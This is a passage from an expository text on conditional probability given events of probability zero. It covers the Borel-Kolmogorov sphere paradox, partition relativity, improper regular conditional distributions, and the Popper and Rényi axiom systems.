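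For the meridian circles through the original poles, this means that the polar region must have a probability of 0.134 conditional on almost every circle. The same holds for the circles through the moved poles and the corresponding new polar region. G belongs to both families. If we treat G like the other circles in each family, we get incompatible values for the same event given the same condition. Easwaran concludes that conditional probability has a third argument, and that we should write it as P(A given B, relative to a partition that contains B).

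We used symmetry to argue that all the meridian circles should give the same value, but not to argue that equal arcs of one circle should be equally probable. Easwaran defends this difference by including the partition in the description of the problem. Turning the globe about its axis moves the meridian circles onto each other, so the family stays the same. Sliding G along itself moves the poles and replaces the family with a different one, so we have no reason to expect equal arcs of G to be equally probable relative to the original family.

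The argument still has a gap, because conglomerability determines almost all the values but never the value for G in particular. Someone could therefore try to give each great circle a single set of conditional probabilities, so that each family of meridian circles contains too few exceptions to matter. Easwaran points out that this is possible, given the axiom of choice and a further assumption about infinite sets, such as the continuum hypothesis. With the continuum hypothesis, we can order the points of the sphere so that only countably many come before any given one. We then calculate the conditional probabilities for each great circle as if its earliest point in this order were the north pole.

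In the family of great circles through a point x, a circle gets the wrong values only if it also contains a point earlier than x. The point opposite x is on all of these circles, but we can delete it as before. Only countably many points are earlier than x, so only countably many circles are then affected. Their total probability is zero, so the integral equation holds for the family.

This seems to show that the sphere doesn't strictly force us to add a third argument. But it is a poor solution in practice, because the conditional probabilities differ from one great circle to the next only because of the arbitrary order, which nobody can describe. Easwaran also notes that the method works only for families of meridian circles, not for every partition. The case for the third argument therefore relies on both conglomerability and the reasonable demand that we treat similar circles alike.

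### What the partition represents

If conditional probability depends on a partition, something in the situation ought to determine which one we use. Easwaran compares the sphere to a well-known puzzle in which every condition has positive probability. The authorities will execute two of three prisoners, and each prisoner is equally likely to survive. Prisoner 3 asks a guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names prisoner 1.

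The third prisoner might reason that "prisoner 1 will die" has probability 2/3, and that "prisoner 1 will die and I will survive" has probability 1/3. Dividing the second by the first gives a probability of survival of 1/2, up from the original 1/3. But the guard would have named somebody in any case. If prisoner 2 is going to survive, the guard has to name prisoner 1, and if the third prisoner is going to survive, we can assume that the guard chooses at random. The probability that the guard names prisoner 1 is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2. The probability that the guard names prisoner 1 and the third prisoner survives is 1/6, and dividing this by 1/2 gives 1/3, so the answer shouldn't have raised the prisoner's hopes.

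The prisoner's mistake was to condition on something that doesn't belong to the right partition. The guard's two possible answers form a partition, but "prisoner 1 will die" and "prisoner 2 will die" don't, because both can be true. Easwaran takes this to show that even in elementary cases we need to know which alternatives our evidence came from.

The comparison is helpful but not exact. "Prisoner 1 will die" and "the guard names prisoner 1" are different events, and the ratio formula gives the correct probability for each. On the sphere, the condition is the same event in every partition. To make the cases match, we would have to specify how someone learned that the point was on G. One instrument might measure the point's longitude, and another its distance from the plane through G. If either placed the point on G to within a small error, the possible positions would form a wedge for the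 longitude measurement and a band for the distance measurement.

In Easwaran's view, each of the main purposes of conditional probability provides a partition in a similar way. An experiment has a range of possible results. A scientist testing hypotheses about a physical quantity has one hypothesis for each value. A decision maker has a set of available acts. Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence explicitly uses a partition. Easwaran admits that some philosophers think evidence doesn't always come from a partition, but he thinks that evidence from an experiment does, and that evidence with probability zero will normally come from an experiment.

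### Different senses or different questions

The philosopher Michael Rescorla offers another defense of the dependence on a partition, comparing it to a puzzle of Gottlob Frege's. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently, so a rational person can believe something about one without believing it about the other. Rescorla thinks that "the point is on a certain meridian circle" and "the point is on the equator" can likewise present one event in two ways. In a passage that Gyenis and colleagues quote, he writes that "credences are rationally sensitive to the way that one represents an event".

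Easwaran isn't convinced. Someone who learns that the morning star is the evening star should stop treating them differently, but the conditional probabilities for G still differ when everybody knows that G belongs to both families. This seems a serious difficulty for the comparison. Rescorla's explanation also applies only to credences, because a chance doesn't depend on how anybody represents an event. He leaves the objective reading of the problem to others.

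Gyenis and colleagues deny that the different values come from different descriptions of the same problem. Changing a description means relabelling the outcomes so that each old label corresponds to exactly one new label and every event in the old description is still an event in the new one. We then also have to relabel the events in the smaller sigma algebra to match, and once we do, Kolmogorov's definition gives the same conditional probabilities as before.

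We can check this with Myrvold's dart example, in which recording the square root of the position seemed to change the probability of 1/4, given 1/4 or 3/4, from 1/2 to 0.37. Suppose we partition the interval by pairing each position in the left half with the position half a unit further along, so that 1/4 goes with 3/4. The definition gives each member of the pair a probability of 1/2, and it still does if we take the square root of every position and keep the same pairs.

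To get 0.37, we have to pair records that are a fixed distance apart on the new scale, so records close to 1/2 are paired with records close to 0.87. This partition differs from the earlier one, although both contain the pair 1/4 and 3/4. The change of scale therefore led to the disagreement only by making a different partition look natural.

Gyenis and colleagues also prove that no relabelling can turn the algebra of parallels into the algebra of meridian circles. Their proof relies on all meridian circles sharing the two poles, whereas different parallels share no points. This makes it less general than it first appears, since we can delete the poles without changing any probabilities. It also doesn't apply to the two families of meridian circles, because we can turn one into the other by rotating the sphere. But the rotation also moves the polar region, and the moved region has the same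 probability relative to the new family as the original region had relative to the old one. So the general point about relabelling is enough without the proof about parallels and meridian circles.

They then argue that geometry is why so many people feel that equal arcs must be equally probable. On both the circle and the sphere, the even distribution is the only one that stays the same under every rotation. But rotations are not part of probability theory. We can match the points of the sphere with the points of a line segment so that every event keeps its probability. The circle then becomes a set of points on the segment with total length zero, and this set may have no symmetry. Since the two models agree on every unconditional probability, those probabilities alone give no reason to prefer an even distribution on the circle.

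Gyenis and colleagues conclude that the meridian circles and the parallels give correct answers to different questions, and that the sphere gives no reason to take conditional probability as primitive. This is persuasive for objective frequencies. The program that chooses a meridian first and the program that chooses a parallel first both work, but using one program's conditional probabilities in the other would give the wrong distribution over the sphere.

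Myrvold agrees that the unconditional probabilities don't determine an answer, but he doesn't think one condition can have several probabilities. He asks how probable it is that the point is closer to the equator than to a pole, given that it is on G. Half the length of G is closer to the equator, but about 0.707 of the surface is, so 1/2 and 0.707 both look plausible. He thinks anyone who wants the answer 1/2 should state the requirement behind it, that conditional probabilities stay the same under rigid rotations of the sphere.

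He shows that this requirement can be met for all circles on the sphere and their arcs. Extending it to stranger conditions causes trouble, for example with the set of points on the equator whose longitude is a rational number. Rotations through rational angles leave this set unchanged, so each of its countably many points would need the same probability. As in the lottery with one ticket for every whole number, we would have to give up countable additivity for probabilities given this set. Myrvold adds that, as far as he knows, it is an open question whether the requirement could be met for every measurable set of points even if we gave up countable additivity in such cases.

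Myrvold's alternative is to treat the values for individual circles as an auxiliary function, as with Levi's coin. On this view, the three values for G don't conflict. We can find the area of the polar region by averaging over meridian circles or over parallels, and the two calculations can use different numbers at G because a single circle contributes nothing to either average. This is the simplest of the defences, but Myrvold has to deny that any of these numbers is the probability of the polar region given G. He therefore saves the standard axioms from the paradox without providing the conditional probability that Hájek asked for.

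### The statistician's objection

In a passage that Easwaran quotes, the statisticians Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld call the dependence on a partition "unacceptable from the point of view of the statistician", who learns only that an event has occurred and has to work out the probabilities from that.

In one of their examples, X and Y are two quantities and Y can't be 0. X/Y is then 0 exactly when X is 0, so "X = 0" and "X/Y = 0" are the same event. Suppose X and Y are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If we use the partition into possible values of X, learning that X = 0 doesn't change the distribution of Y, so the probability that Y is between −1 and 1 is still about 0.68. If we use the partition into possible values of X/Y, that probability falls to 1 − e^(−1/2), or about 0.39.

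The difference arises for the same reason as the wedges on the sphere. X/Y is between −0.01 and 0.01 whenever X is less than a hundredth of the size of Y. This allows X a wider range of values when Y is far from 0, so learning that X/Y is close to 0, unlike learning that X is close to 0, is evidence that Y is far from 0.

The objection has little force if the statistician knows which quantity somebody measured. Any real measurement of X or X/Y has a margin of error, so the ratio formula applies and gives a value close to 0.68 for X and close to 0.39 for X/Y. A statistician who ignored the difference would make bad predictions. Easwaran's reply therefore seems right for experimental evidence.

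But suppose the statistician is given only the event. The only partition available would then be "X = 0" and "X is not 0". As Gyenis and colleagues point out for the corresponding partition of the sphere, the integral equation doesn't constrain probabilities given the member with probability zero, so every distribution of Y satisfies it. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld want a single answer here, and Kolmogorov's definition doesn't give one. Perhaps it shouldn't, if the example doesn't determine an answer. Still, this is a limitation for anyone who hoped the definition would replace the ratio formula wherever the ratio is undefined.

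It matters more for suppositions than for evidence. We can suppose that the point is on the equator without imagining an instrument that reported it, and we can ask what would then be probable without having a list of alternatives in mind. Easwaran's three main purposes for conditional probability all come with such a list, but Hájek's argument is about an ordinary concept that people often apply to isolated suppositions.

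Someone on Hájek's side could also argue that the dependence on a partition counts against the ratio formula, because the formula contains only A and B and so leaves the partition out. A defender can answer that the partition makes a difference only when the condition has probability zero, where the ratio is undefined. This answer protects the formula as a constraint on conditional probability, but the formula is still incomplete as a general analysis.

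Someone who wants to avoid the third argument could instead replace the partition with a fuller statement of the problem. For example, "the point is on G" could become "the instrument that measures longitude puts the point on G" or "the instrument that measures distance from G reads zero". These are different events, like the guard's answer and the prisoner's death. The polar region could then have a probability of 0.134 given one and 1/3 given the other, and an ordinary function of two propositions could represent both values.

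This is an attractive way to keep P(A given B) as a function of two arguments, and it fits the way people describe evidence. However, if the instruments are perfectly precise, each exact reading still has probability zero. We found the values 0.134 and 1/3 by considering all the readings each instrument could have given, so the calculation still depends on the partition even though the notation no longer shows it. Someone who takes conditional probability as primitive can say that the values are part of the person's credences and need no calculation. They would then have to explain why a rational person's credences given the different readings should average to 0.134, as the integral equation requires.

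## When Kolmogorov's conditional probabilities misbehave

Even after we choose a partition, Kolmogorov's integral equation doesn't settle the probabilities conditional on any single member that has probability zero. Suppose we divide the sphere into parallels and use the solution that makes equal arcs of each parallel equally probable. We can then change the values for the equator alone, so that a point on the equator is certain to be in the western hemisphere. The new values also satisfy the equation, since the equator has probability zero.

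A uniform distribution over the sphere is therefore compatible with any distribution along the equator. So even with a natural partition, Kolmogorov's definition allows but doesn't require Hájek's answer of 1/2 for the western hemisphere. But this helps his larger argument, because it suggests that unconditional probabilities don't determine the conditional ones.

### How far two solutions can differ

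For any single event, two solutions can disagree only given conditions whose total probability is zero. But there are uncountably many events, and the exceptions for all of them together might have a total probability above zero. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2001), in *Improper Regular Conditional Distributions*, show that this can't happen if the algebra of events is countably generated, meaning that we can build it from a countable list of events by taking complements and countable unions. For the dart, the intervals with fractions as endpoints generate all the usual events (the Borel sets), so two solutions agree about every event at once, except given conditions whose total probability is zero.

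Without that assumption, two solutions can differ at every landing point. Suppose that the only events are countable sets of landing points and their complements, and that we condition on this same algebra. One solution gives an event probability 1 if it contains the actual landing point and 0 if it doesn't. Another always gives an event its unconditional probability, which is 0 for a countable set and 1 for the complement of one. For any particular event, the two solutions differ at only countably many landing points. But wherever the dart lands, they differ on the event that it landed exactly there, which has probability 1 in the first solution and 0 in the second.

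According to Seidenfeld and colleagues, Kolmogorov defended his treatment of the sphere by pointing out that any two conditioning algebras can conflict only on a set of probability zero. For example, two families of meridian circles with different poles share only one circle, and we could change the conditional probabilities given that circle in one family to match the other. But every great circle belongs to infinitely many such families. Across enough families, the conflicts may no longer be confined to a set of probability zero.

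### Requiring continuity

One way to remove the freedom is to require a continuous probability density, as Easwaran suggests for the sphere. If we measure longitude x and latitude y in radians, the uniform distribution has the density cos(y)/4π. Along the equator this is 1/4π at every longitude. Scaling it so that the total is 1 gives 1/2π, which makes equal arcs equally probable. To put all the equator's probability in the western hemisphere, we would need a density that jumps at latitude 0. Only one continuous density produces the uniform distribution, because two continuous densities that differ at a point also differ throughout a small region around it, and so give that region different probabilities.

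This works for the equator as a member of the family of parallels, but it doesn't tell us which family to use, since the density is also continuous if we measure latitude and longitude from other poles. Easwaran also sees no reason to think that a continuous density always exists. For example, suppose a point lands in a unit square. Its height y is evenly distributed in the left half but has density 2y in the right half. The probability of a height below 1/2 is then 1/2 given any position left of the middle and 1/4 given any position right of it, so continuity can't determine the probability given the exact middle.

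Requiring continuity can even give the wrong value. Suppose a machine releases a green ball if the dart lands exactly on 1/4, and a red ball otherwise. The probability of a green ball given that the dart lands on 1/4 should be 1. But it is 0 given every other point, so the only continuous solution makes it 0 at 1/4 as well.

Easwaran admits that he doesn't know what a better general requirement would be, and takes this as some reason to regard conditional probability as at least as fundamental as unconditional probability. Rescorla (2023), in *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, says the problem isn't fatal, but suggests that we may need further constraints on how people update. The freedom to choose between solutions is nearly harmless when people update on accurate measurements. If two people share all their unconditional credences about the dart but use different solutions, they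 can be certain in advance that they will agree after learning where it landed. The freedom matters more when we consider a single supposition, such as that the point is on the equator.

### When no solution exists

For each event taken separately, the Radon-Nikodym theorem guarantees a solution. Someone who wants to update needs more than this, because the values for all the events, given a particular outcome, must together form a probability function. For any two exclusive events, the solutions add up correctly except on a set of probability zero. But there can be uncountably many such pairs, and the exceptions could cover every outcome. If the values do fit together, mathematicians call the result a regular conditional distribution. (This use of "regular" has nothing to do with regularity.)

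The standard example of a failure starts with the evenly distributed dart and the Borel sets, and adds a non-measurable set N to the events. We can choose N and extend the probability function so that, for every Borel set B, the probability that the dart lands in both N and B is half the probability that it lands in B. We then condition on the algebra of Borel sets, which amounts to learning exactly where the dart landed.

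N causes no difficulty on its own. If g(x) is 1/2 for every landing point x, its integral over any Borel set B is P(B)/2, as the equation requires. Any other solution for N also equals 1/2 at almost every point.

Each interval with rational endpoints must have probability 1 given almost every point inside it and 0 given almost every point outside it. There are only countably many of these intervals, so all the exceptions together have probability zero. Given any other point x, every such interval around x has probability 1, and by countable additivity so does the single point x. But x is either in N or outside it, so N must have probability 1 or 0 given x. This contradicts the value of 1/2, so no regular conditional distribution exists.

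Kolmogorov's definition also requires the solution to be measurable, which means that the set of points where it takes a given value must belong to the conditioning algebra. Because N isn't a Borel set, this excludes the natural solution, which gives N probability 1 at the points in N and 0 elsewhere. In Dorr's example, a lamp lights when a spinner stops at one of the points that God has blessed. If we gave "the lamp will light" a probability of 1/2 in the same way as N, Kolmogorov's definition couldn't represent someone who knows which points are blessed and will learn exactly where the spinner stopped.

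Easwaran replies with a theorem from Patrick Billingsley's textbook on probability. If all the events concern the value of one random variable, meaning a numerical quantity that depends on the outcome, then a regular conditional distribution exists for every smaller sigma algebra, and the problem does not arise. The result extends to events that concern finitely many random variables, which seems to cover most scientific applications.

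Easwaran argues that the theorem covers everything a human could have credences about. A finite mind can use only countably many sentences, so we can number them and define a quantity T by adding 1/2ⁱ for every sentence number i that is true. For instance, if sentences 1 and 3 are true and sentence 2 is false, T begins 0.101 in binary. Every possibility makes infinitely many sentences true and infinitely many false, so no two possibilities that differ on some sentence have the same value of T. Any event we can build from the sentences is therefore an event about T, and the theorem applies.

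This is a good reply, because the example depends on treating N as an event, and the sentences generate no such event. Seidenfeld and colleagues note that the textbooks all use a non-measurable set here for a reason. They prove that if we condition on a countably generated algebra that contains every one-point set, a regular conditional distribution exists only if each event differs from some member of that algebra by a set of probability zero. The defender of Kolmogorov's definition already had to exclude non-measurable sets to answer Hájek's examples about them, so this reply requires no further restriction.

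### A point with probability zero given itself

The most surprising complaint is that a solution can exist and still assign probability 0 to a condition given itself. A regular conditional distribution is proper if, given each outcome, it assigns probability 1 to every event in the conditioning algebra that contains that outcome, and improper otherwise.

Suppose the dart is again equally likely to land in regions of equal length, and all the Borel sets are events. This time, we condition on the smaller algebra that contains only the countable sets and their complements. For every event B and every landing point x, let

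g(x) = P(B).

The values at each point form a probability function because they are the original probabilities. The integral equation requires that, for every set A in the smaller algebra, the integral of g over A equals P(A and B). Since g is constant, the integral is P(A) × P(B). If A is countable, P(A) and P(A and B) are both 0, so both sides are 0. If the complement of A is countable, P(A) is 1 and P(A and B) equals P(B), so both sides are P(B).

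But each single point is a countable set, so it belongs to the conditioning algebra. If B is the event that the dart lands on 1/4, then g(1/4) is P(B), which is 0. The dart therefore has probability 0 of landing on 1/4 given that it lands on 1/4, and the same goes for every other point.

Choosing a different solution wouldn't help. The Borel sets are countably generated, so every solution must agree with this one at almost every point. The obvious alternative gives B probability 1 at the points in B and 0 elsewhere, but it isn't measurable. For example, if B is the left half of the interval, the points with the value 1 form neither a countable set nor the complement of one.

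Hájek regards it as self-evident that a possible proposition has probability 1 given itself, so he has to count impropriety as a serious defect in any account of conditional probability. Seidenfeld and colleagues likewise say that an improper conditional distribution cannot represent coherent degrees of belief. They infer that conditioning on an algebra differs from conditioning on the events in it.

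Impropriety also leads to bad decisions. Suppose someone plans to update by this solution and learns that the dart landed on 1/4. Their credence that it landed there is still 0, so for a penny they would sell a bet that pays £1 if it did. Meehan and Zhang (2020), in *Kolmogorov Conditionalizers Can Be Dutch Booked*, call such a plan intuitively irrational and propose a revised updating rule that avoids it.

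### The conditions for impropriety

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result in 1975. As Rescorla states it, if the algebra of all events is countably generated but the conditioning algebra isn't, no regular conditional distribution is proper everywhere. The dart example meets the first condition, and it meets the second because its conditioning algebra, which consists of the countable sets and their complements, isn't countably generated.

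This theorem doesn't establish how widespread the failures are, but Seidenfeld and colleagues find conditions under which they are as bad as possible. The smallest non-empty events in the conditioning algebra, called its atoms, must cover all the outcomes and each have probability 0, and every event in the algebra must have probability 0 or 1. The unconditional probabilities then provide a solution, by the same calculation as for the dart, in which each atom has probability 0 given itself. If the algebra of all events is countably generated, every other solution has the same defect at almost every outcome.

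One of their examples is an endless series of tosses of a fair coin. A tail event is one that doesn't depend on any finite number of tosses, such as "all but finitely many tosses land heads". Kolmogorov proved that every tail event has probability 0 or 1. Two sequences belong to the same atom if they differ in only finitely many places, so each atom is countable and has probability 0. The atom that contains the actual sequence therefore still has probability 0 given all the information in the tail events.

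The solution gives every tail event a probability of 0 or 1, so someone who used it would be certain about each tail event but wrong about some of them. Berti and Rigo's *0-1 Laws for Regular Conditional Distributions* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this kind of certainty, including for tail events.

An argument by Dubins shows why a proper solution is impossible here. Such a solution would have to put all its probability on the countably many sequences in the actual atom. At least one of them would then have the highest probability, and we could choose one such sequence from each atom. Let V be the set of chosen sequences. Reversing the results of the same finitely many tosses in every member of V gives another set with the same probability. There are countably many ways to do this, and the resulting sets don't overlap and together cover all the sequences. Their equal probabilities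 would have to add up to 1, which is impossible. The same reasoning shows that Vitali's set on the circle has no probability, but V would have to have one, because we would have chosen its members with a measurable function.

### The algebra that a partition generates

Easwaran replies that the example of the dart uses the wrong algebra. We want to condition on a partition, in this case the partition into single points. There are two ways to turn a partition into an algebra:

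- The generated algebra is the smallest sigma algebra that contains every member of the partition. For single points, it consists of the countable sets and their complements.
- The restriction consists of all the events that don't cut across any member of the partition, so each member is either entirely inside the event or entirely outside it. No set can cut across a single point, so here the restriction contains all the Borel sets.

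If we use the restriction, the constant solution no longer satisfies the equation. For example, if A and B are both the left half of the interval, the integral of P(B) over A is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, but P(A and B) is 1/2. Any solution must give the dart probability 1 of landing on x given that it lands on x, for almost every point x. This follows from the same argument about intervals that we used for N.

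The restriction seems right. The generated algebra leaves out events that the evidence settles. For example, somebody who learns that the dart landed on 1/4 also learns that it landed in the left half, but the left half isn't in the algebra.

The reply works whenever the restriction is countably generated. This condition covers every partition into the possible values of a random variable, such as an exact position, energy or chance of heads. Easwaran claims that it should also cover any partition that a finite human mind can grasp.

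The reply doesn't cover the coin tosses. Suppose a partition puts two sequences together if they differ in only finitely many places. The events that don't cut across any member of this partition are exactly the tail events, so the restriction is the tail algebra, and the impropriety remains. Easwaran therefore has to say that nobody could use this partition. Rescorla agrees with him that conditioning on an algebra that isn't countably generated requires being able to entertain uncountably many propositions at once. He adds that tail events matter in probability theory, but he knows of no scientific application that uses the tail algebra to model how people update.

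Some members of the partition are still easy to understand, such as "all but finitely many tosses land heads", and we can surely suppose that this one is true. Because the solution isn't unique, we can repair it for this member by replacing its values there with any probability function that gives the member probability 1. We can do the same for every member that anyone could describe in a language, since a language has only countably many finite descriptions and countably many members have a total probability of zero. So no supposition that a person can express needs to have probability 0 given itself. However, we choose the new values ourselves, and the unconditional probabilities don't constrain them. This answers the charge of impropriety for those suppositions, but it gives Hájek further evidence that conditional probabilities contain something that unconditional ones don't.

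### Exceptions with probability zero

Even if the conditioning algebra is countably generated, we know only that the solution is proper at almost every outcome. We can sometimes, but not always, remove the exceptions by changing the solution. Blackwell and Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski proved in 1963 that a solution given the value of a random variable can be proper everywhere only if the variable's possible values form a Borel set. Many random variables don't meet this condition.

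Rescorla points out that dismissing the exceptions because they have probability zero assumes that people learn only truths. A faulty instrument could make someone certain of an exceptional value when the true value is an ordinary one. They might think such an error quite likely while giving the exceptional values a credence of 0. If it happened, their plan for updating would require them to doubt what they had become certain of.

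He also shows that a common scientific setup avoids the difficulty. Suppose each outcome consists of an unknown state of the world and some data, and a scientist conditions on the data. For example, the state might be a coin's chance of heads, and the data the results of several tosses. If the events are of the ordinary kind covered by the existence theorem, some solution is proper everywhere.

In the remaining cases, the integral equation doesn't seem to cause the impropriety. Rescorla cites a theorem by D. Ramachandran which implies that, when some solution to the equation is proper almost everywhere, some solution is proper everywhere if any measurable and countably additive updating rule is. Dropping the equation but keeping the other requirements therefore gains nothing. Someone who insists on propriety in every case has to give up measurability or countable additivity, and Rescorla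 thinks both are too valuable to lose. Seidenfeld and colleagues turn instead to finitely additive probability, which makes every conditional probability proper, but they acknowledge that it sometimes violates the integral equation.

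## Axiom systems that start from conditional probability

In Kolmogorov's theory we have to derive P(B given B) = 1, and the derivation sometimes fails. If conditional probability is primitive, P(B given B) = 1 can be an axiom. Popper, Rényi and the mathematician Lester Dubins each proposed axioms for a function of two events, and de Finetti's work led to a more permissive theory. These systems have largely the same rules for relating conditional probabilities to one another, but differ in which conditions they allow and whether they require countable additivity.

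### Popper's axioms

Popper wanted to allow conditions of probability zero because he thought that universal scientific laws have probability zero in an infinite universe. Such a law entails infinitely many predictions, and Popper took its probability to be the product of theirs, which he thought must be zero. To ask what the law makes probable, we would then have to "operate with second arguments of zero absolute probability". Whiting (2014), in *Applying Popper’s Probability*, objects that an infinite product of numbers below 1 need not be zero. For example, 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × ..., with factors 1 − 1/n², equals 1/2. But the dart and Levi's coin examples give other reasons to allow such conditions.

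Popper's axioms, which Whiting takes from *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), are as follows:

1. The function has at least two different values.
2. If P(A given C) = P(B given C) for every C, then P(D given A) = P(D given B) for every D.
3. P(A given A) = P(B given B).
4. P(A and B given C) is at most P(A given C).
5. P(A and B given C) = P(A given B and C) × P(B given C).
6. P(A given B) + P(not-A given B) = P(B given B), unless P(C given B) = P(B given B) for every C.

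Popper derives the numbers 0 and 1 instead of putting them in the axioms. By axiom 3, every proposition has the same probability given itself, say k. By axiom 5, the probability of "A and A and A" given A is k², and by axiom 4 this is at most k, so k must be between 0 and 1. Popper then uses axiom 6 to show that k is 1.

The axioms don't assume any laws of logic either. Popper proved that if we treat propositions as the same when they have the same probability under every condition, they obey the usual laws for "and", "or" and "not". *On requirements for conditional probability functions* (1960) uses this result to relate Popper's requirements to more familiar ones that assume the laws of logic.

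The philosopher Bas van Fraassen restated the system in 1976 for events, whose logic is already settled. If we write out the first rule separately, as Brickhill and Horsten do, there are three axioms:

- P(B given B) = 1 for every event B.
- For each event B, the values P(A given B) either form an ordinary probability function or are 1 for every A.
- P(A and B given C) = P(A given B and C) × P(B given C) for all events A, B and C.

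An ordinary probability function here must be finitely additive, and we can also require countable additivity. For sentences, Brickhill and Horsten also require that if A and B each have probability 1 given the other, conditioning on A gives the same probabilities as conditioning on B.

We need the first axiom because the other two allow someone to ignore every supposition. Suppose someone is sure that a die shows five. Under every condition, they give probability 1 to each event that includes five and probability 0 to every other event. The multiplication axiom holds, since five belongs to "A and B" exactly when it belongs to both A and B. But P(even given even) is 0, which the first axiom rules out.

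### Conditions that make everything certain

The second axiom has an exception because the condition can be an impossible event, such as the die showing seven. By the first axiom, "seven" has probability 1 given "seven". An ordinary probability function would give this impossible event probability 0, so everything must instead have probability 1 given "seven", just as everything follows from a contradiction in logic. Leblanc and Morgan call a condition abnormal if everything has probability 1 given it, and normal otherwise.

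An abnormal condition B has probability 0 given any normal condition C. To prove this, let F be an impossible event. The multiplication axiom gives

P(F and C given B) = P(F given B and C) × P(C given B).

Everything has probability 1 given B, so P(F given B and C) must be 1. The axiom also gives

P(F and B given C) = P(F given B and C) × P(B given C).

The left side is 0 because C is normal, and the first factor on the right is 1, as just shown. So P(B given C) is 0, as it would be if B were impossible.

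But the axioms don't require B to be impossible. Adams's convention, which sets P(A given B) to 1 whenever P(B) is zero, satisfies all three. A defender of the ratio can therefore turn any ordinary probability function into a Popper function by making every condition of probability zero abnormal. The probability that the dart misses 1/4, given that it lands on 1/4, would then be 1. To exclude this, Hájek has to add that every event that could happen is a normal condition. This resembles regularity but doesn't require any event to have positive unconditional probability.

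### Recovering the ratio formula

Let T be a necessary truth, and define P(A) as P(A given T). If we use T as the background condition in the multiplication axiom, we get

P(A and B given T) = P(A given B and T) × P(B given T).

"B and T" is the same event as B, so this says that

P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B).

If P(B) is above zero, we can divide by it to get the ratio formula. If P(B) is zero, any value for the conditional probability satisfies the equation, as with the dart pair.

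But the axiom holds for every background C, so a value that T leaves open may still have to fit others. Whenever P(B given C) is above zero,

P(A given B and C) = P(A and B given C) / P(B given C).

For example, suppose the dart is equally likely to land on each of three points, given that it lands on one of them. Then the first two points must each have probability (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, given that it lands on one of those two. The unconditional probabilities don't determine this, since they are all zero.

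### A die known to have landed odd

Suppose somebody has seen a fair die land on an odd number but not which one. We can represent their opinions with two layers:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Second layer | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The first layer gives the unconditional probabilities. To find P(A given B), we use the first layer that gives B positive probability, and calculate the ratio there. "Even" has probability 0 in the first layer and 1 in the second, so

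P(two given even) = (1/3) / 1 = 1/3,

although P(even) is 0. "One or two" has probability 1/3 in the first layer, all of it from "one", so P(two given one or two) is 0. The person falls back on the second layer only if the condition excludes everything they thought possible.

The multiplication axiom holds for the first of these values. With T as background, P(two and even) = P(two given even) × P(even) becomes 0 = 1/3 × 0. A more demanding test uses "even" as background:

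P(two given even) = P(two given two or four) × P(two or four given even) = 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

Halpern describes layers as a series of hypotheses about how the world works. A person uses the main hypothesis until something happens that it gave probability zero, and then moves to the next. In this example, the main hypothesis is that the person saw the die correctly, and the second layer represents what they would think if they hadn't.

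It isn't obvious how they acquire this second layer. Suppose that before looking, they have a single layer that gives each face 1/6. The natural way to update a two-place function on evidence E is

new P(A given C) = old P(A given C and E).

If E is "odd" and C is "even", then "C and E" is impossible and therefore abnormal. After the update, "even" has probability 1 given "even", as Hájek wants, but "odd" also has probability 1 given "even".

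To avoid this, the person can keep the old function and use its P(A given C and E) if C is compatible with the evidence E, or its P(A given C) if not. This rule produces the two layers in the table. But the axioms don't require it, so Popper's system needs a separate updating rule to handle Hájek's examples of conditions already ruled out.

### Rényi's restricted conditions

Rényi's axioms allow only some events as conditions. In his 1970 version, as *Conditional probability and improper priors* presents it, the permitted conditions form a "bunch", which satisfies three rules:

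- If B and C are in the bunch, so is "B or C".
- Some list of members of the bunch together covers the whole sample space.
- The impossible event is not in the bunch.

Each condition in the bunch has a countably additive probability function. If B and C are both in the bunch and B is part of C, then P(B given C) must be above zero, and

P(A given B) = P(A and B given C) / P(B given C).

In Rényi's system, a version of the ratio formula is an axiom. The condition B doesn't need an unconditional probability, but it must have positive probability given any larger condition in the bunch.

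This suits length on the whole real line, whose total is infinite. The bunch can contain every interval of length 1 that starts at a whole or half number, and all finite unions of these intervals, with probability spread evenly over each condition. We can then recover length from the conditional probabilities. For example, we can measure the interval from 5 to 6.5 using the interval from 0 to 1 as the unit. Given that a point lies in one of the two, it lies in the longer interval with probability 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 and in the unit interval with probability 0.4. The ratio 0.6/0.4 is 1.5, the length of the longer interval. In general, the conditional probabilities determine a single measure, apart from the choice of unit.

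The 1970 system doesn't help with exact landing points. If the interval from 0 to 1 is in the bunch, then "the dart lands on 1/4" can't be, because it has probability 0 given the interval. The system doesn't help with Joe's coin either, at least if we list only the outcomes "heads", "tails" and "no toss". With finitely many outcomes, finitely many members of the bunch cover the sample space, so their union, the necessary truth T, is also in the bunch. "Joe tosses the coin" therefore has an unconditional probability.

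Rényi's original 1955 system is more flexible. It allows any collection of possible events as conditions, and requires only that P(B given B) = 1, that probabilities are countably additive, and that the multiplication axiom holds where its terms are defined. Heads can then have a probability of 1/2 given that Joe tosses the coin, even if the toss is the only condition and has no unconditional probability.

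In 1956, Rényi showed that we can represent many such systems by an ordered family of measures, some of which may have infinite totals. For the dart, we can use length when the condition has positive length, and count points when the condition is a finite set, which has length zero. The probability of 1/4 given 1/4 or 3/4 is then 1/2. "The dart lands on a fraction" can't be a condition here, because the set of fractions has length zero and infinitely many members. Excluding it lets us treat all finite sets of points alike without giving up countable additivity.

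The drawback is that with too few conditions, the axioms can allow inconsistent probabilities. In an example adapted from Halpern, Ann, Bea, Cal and Dee run a race, and each condition says that one of a particular pair wins. Given that the winner is one of the two being compared, someone thinks that Ann and Bea are equally likely to win, Cal and Dee are equally likely, Cal is twice as likely as Ann, and Bea is twice as likely as Dee. Cal should then be twice as likely as Bea and four times as likely as Dee, which contradicts the judgment that Cal and Dee are equally likely. The axioms don't rule this out because no condition contains another.

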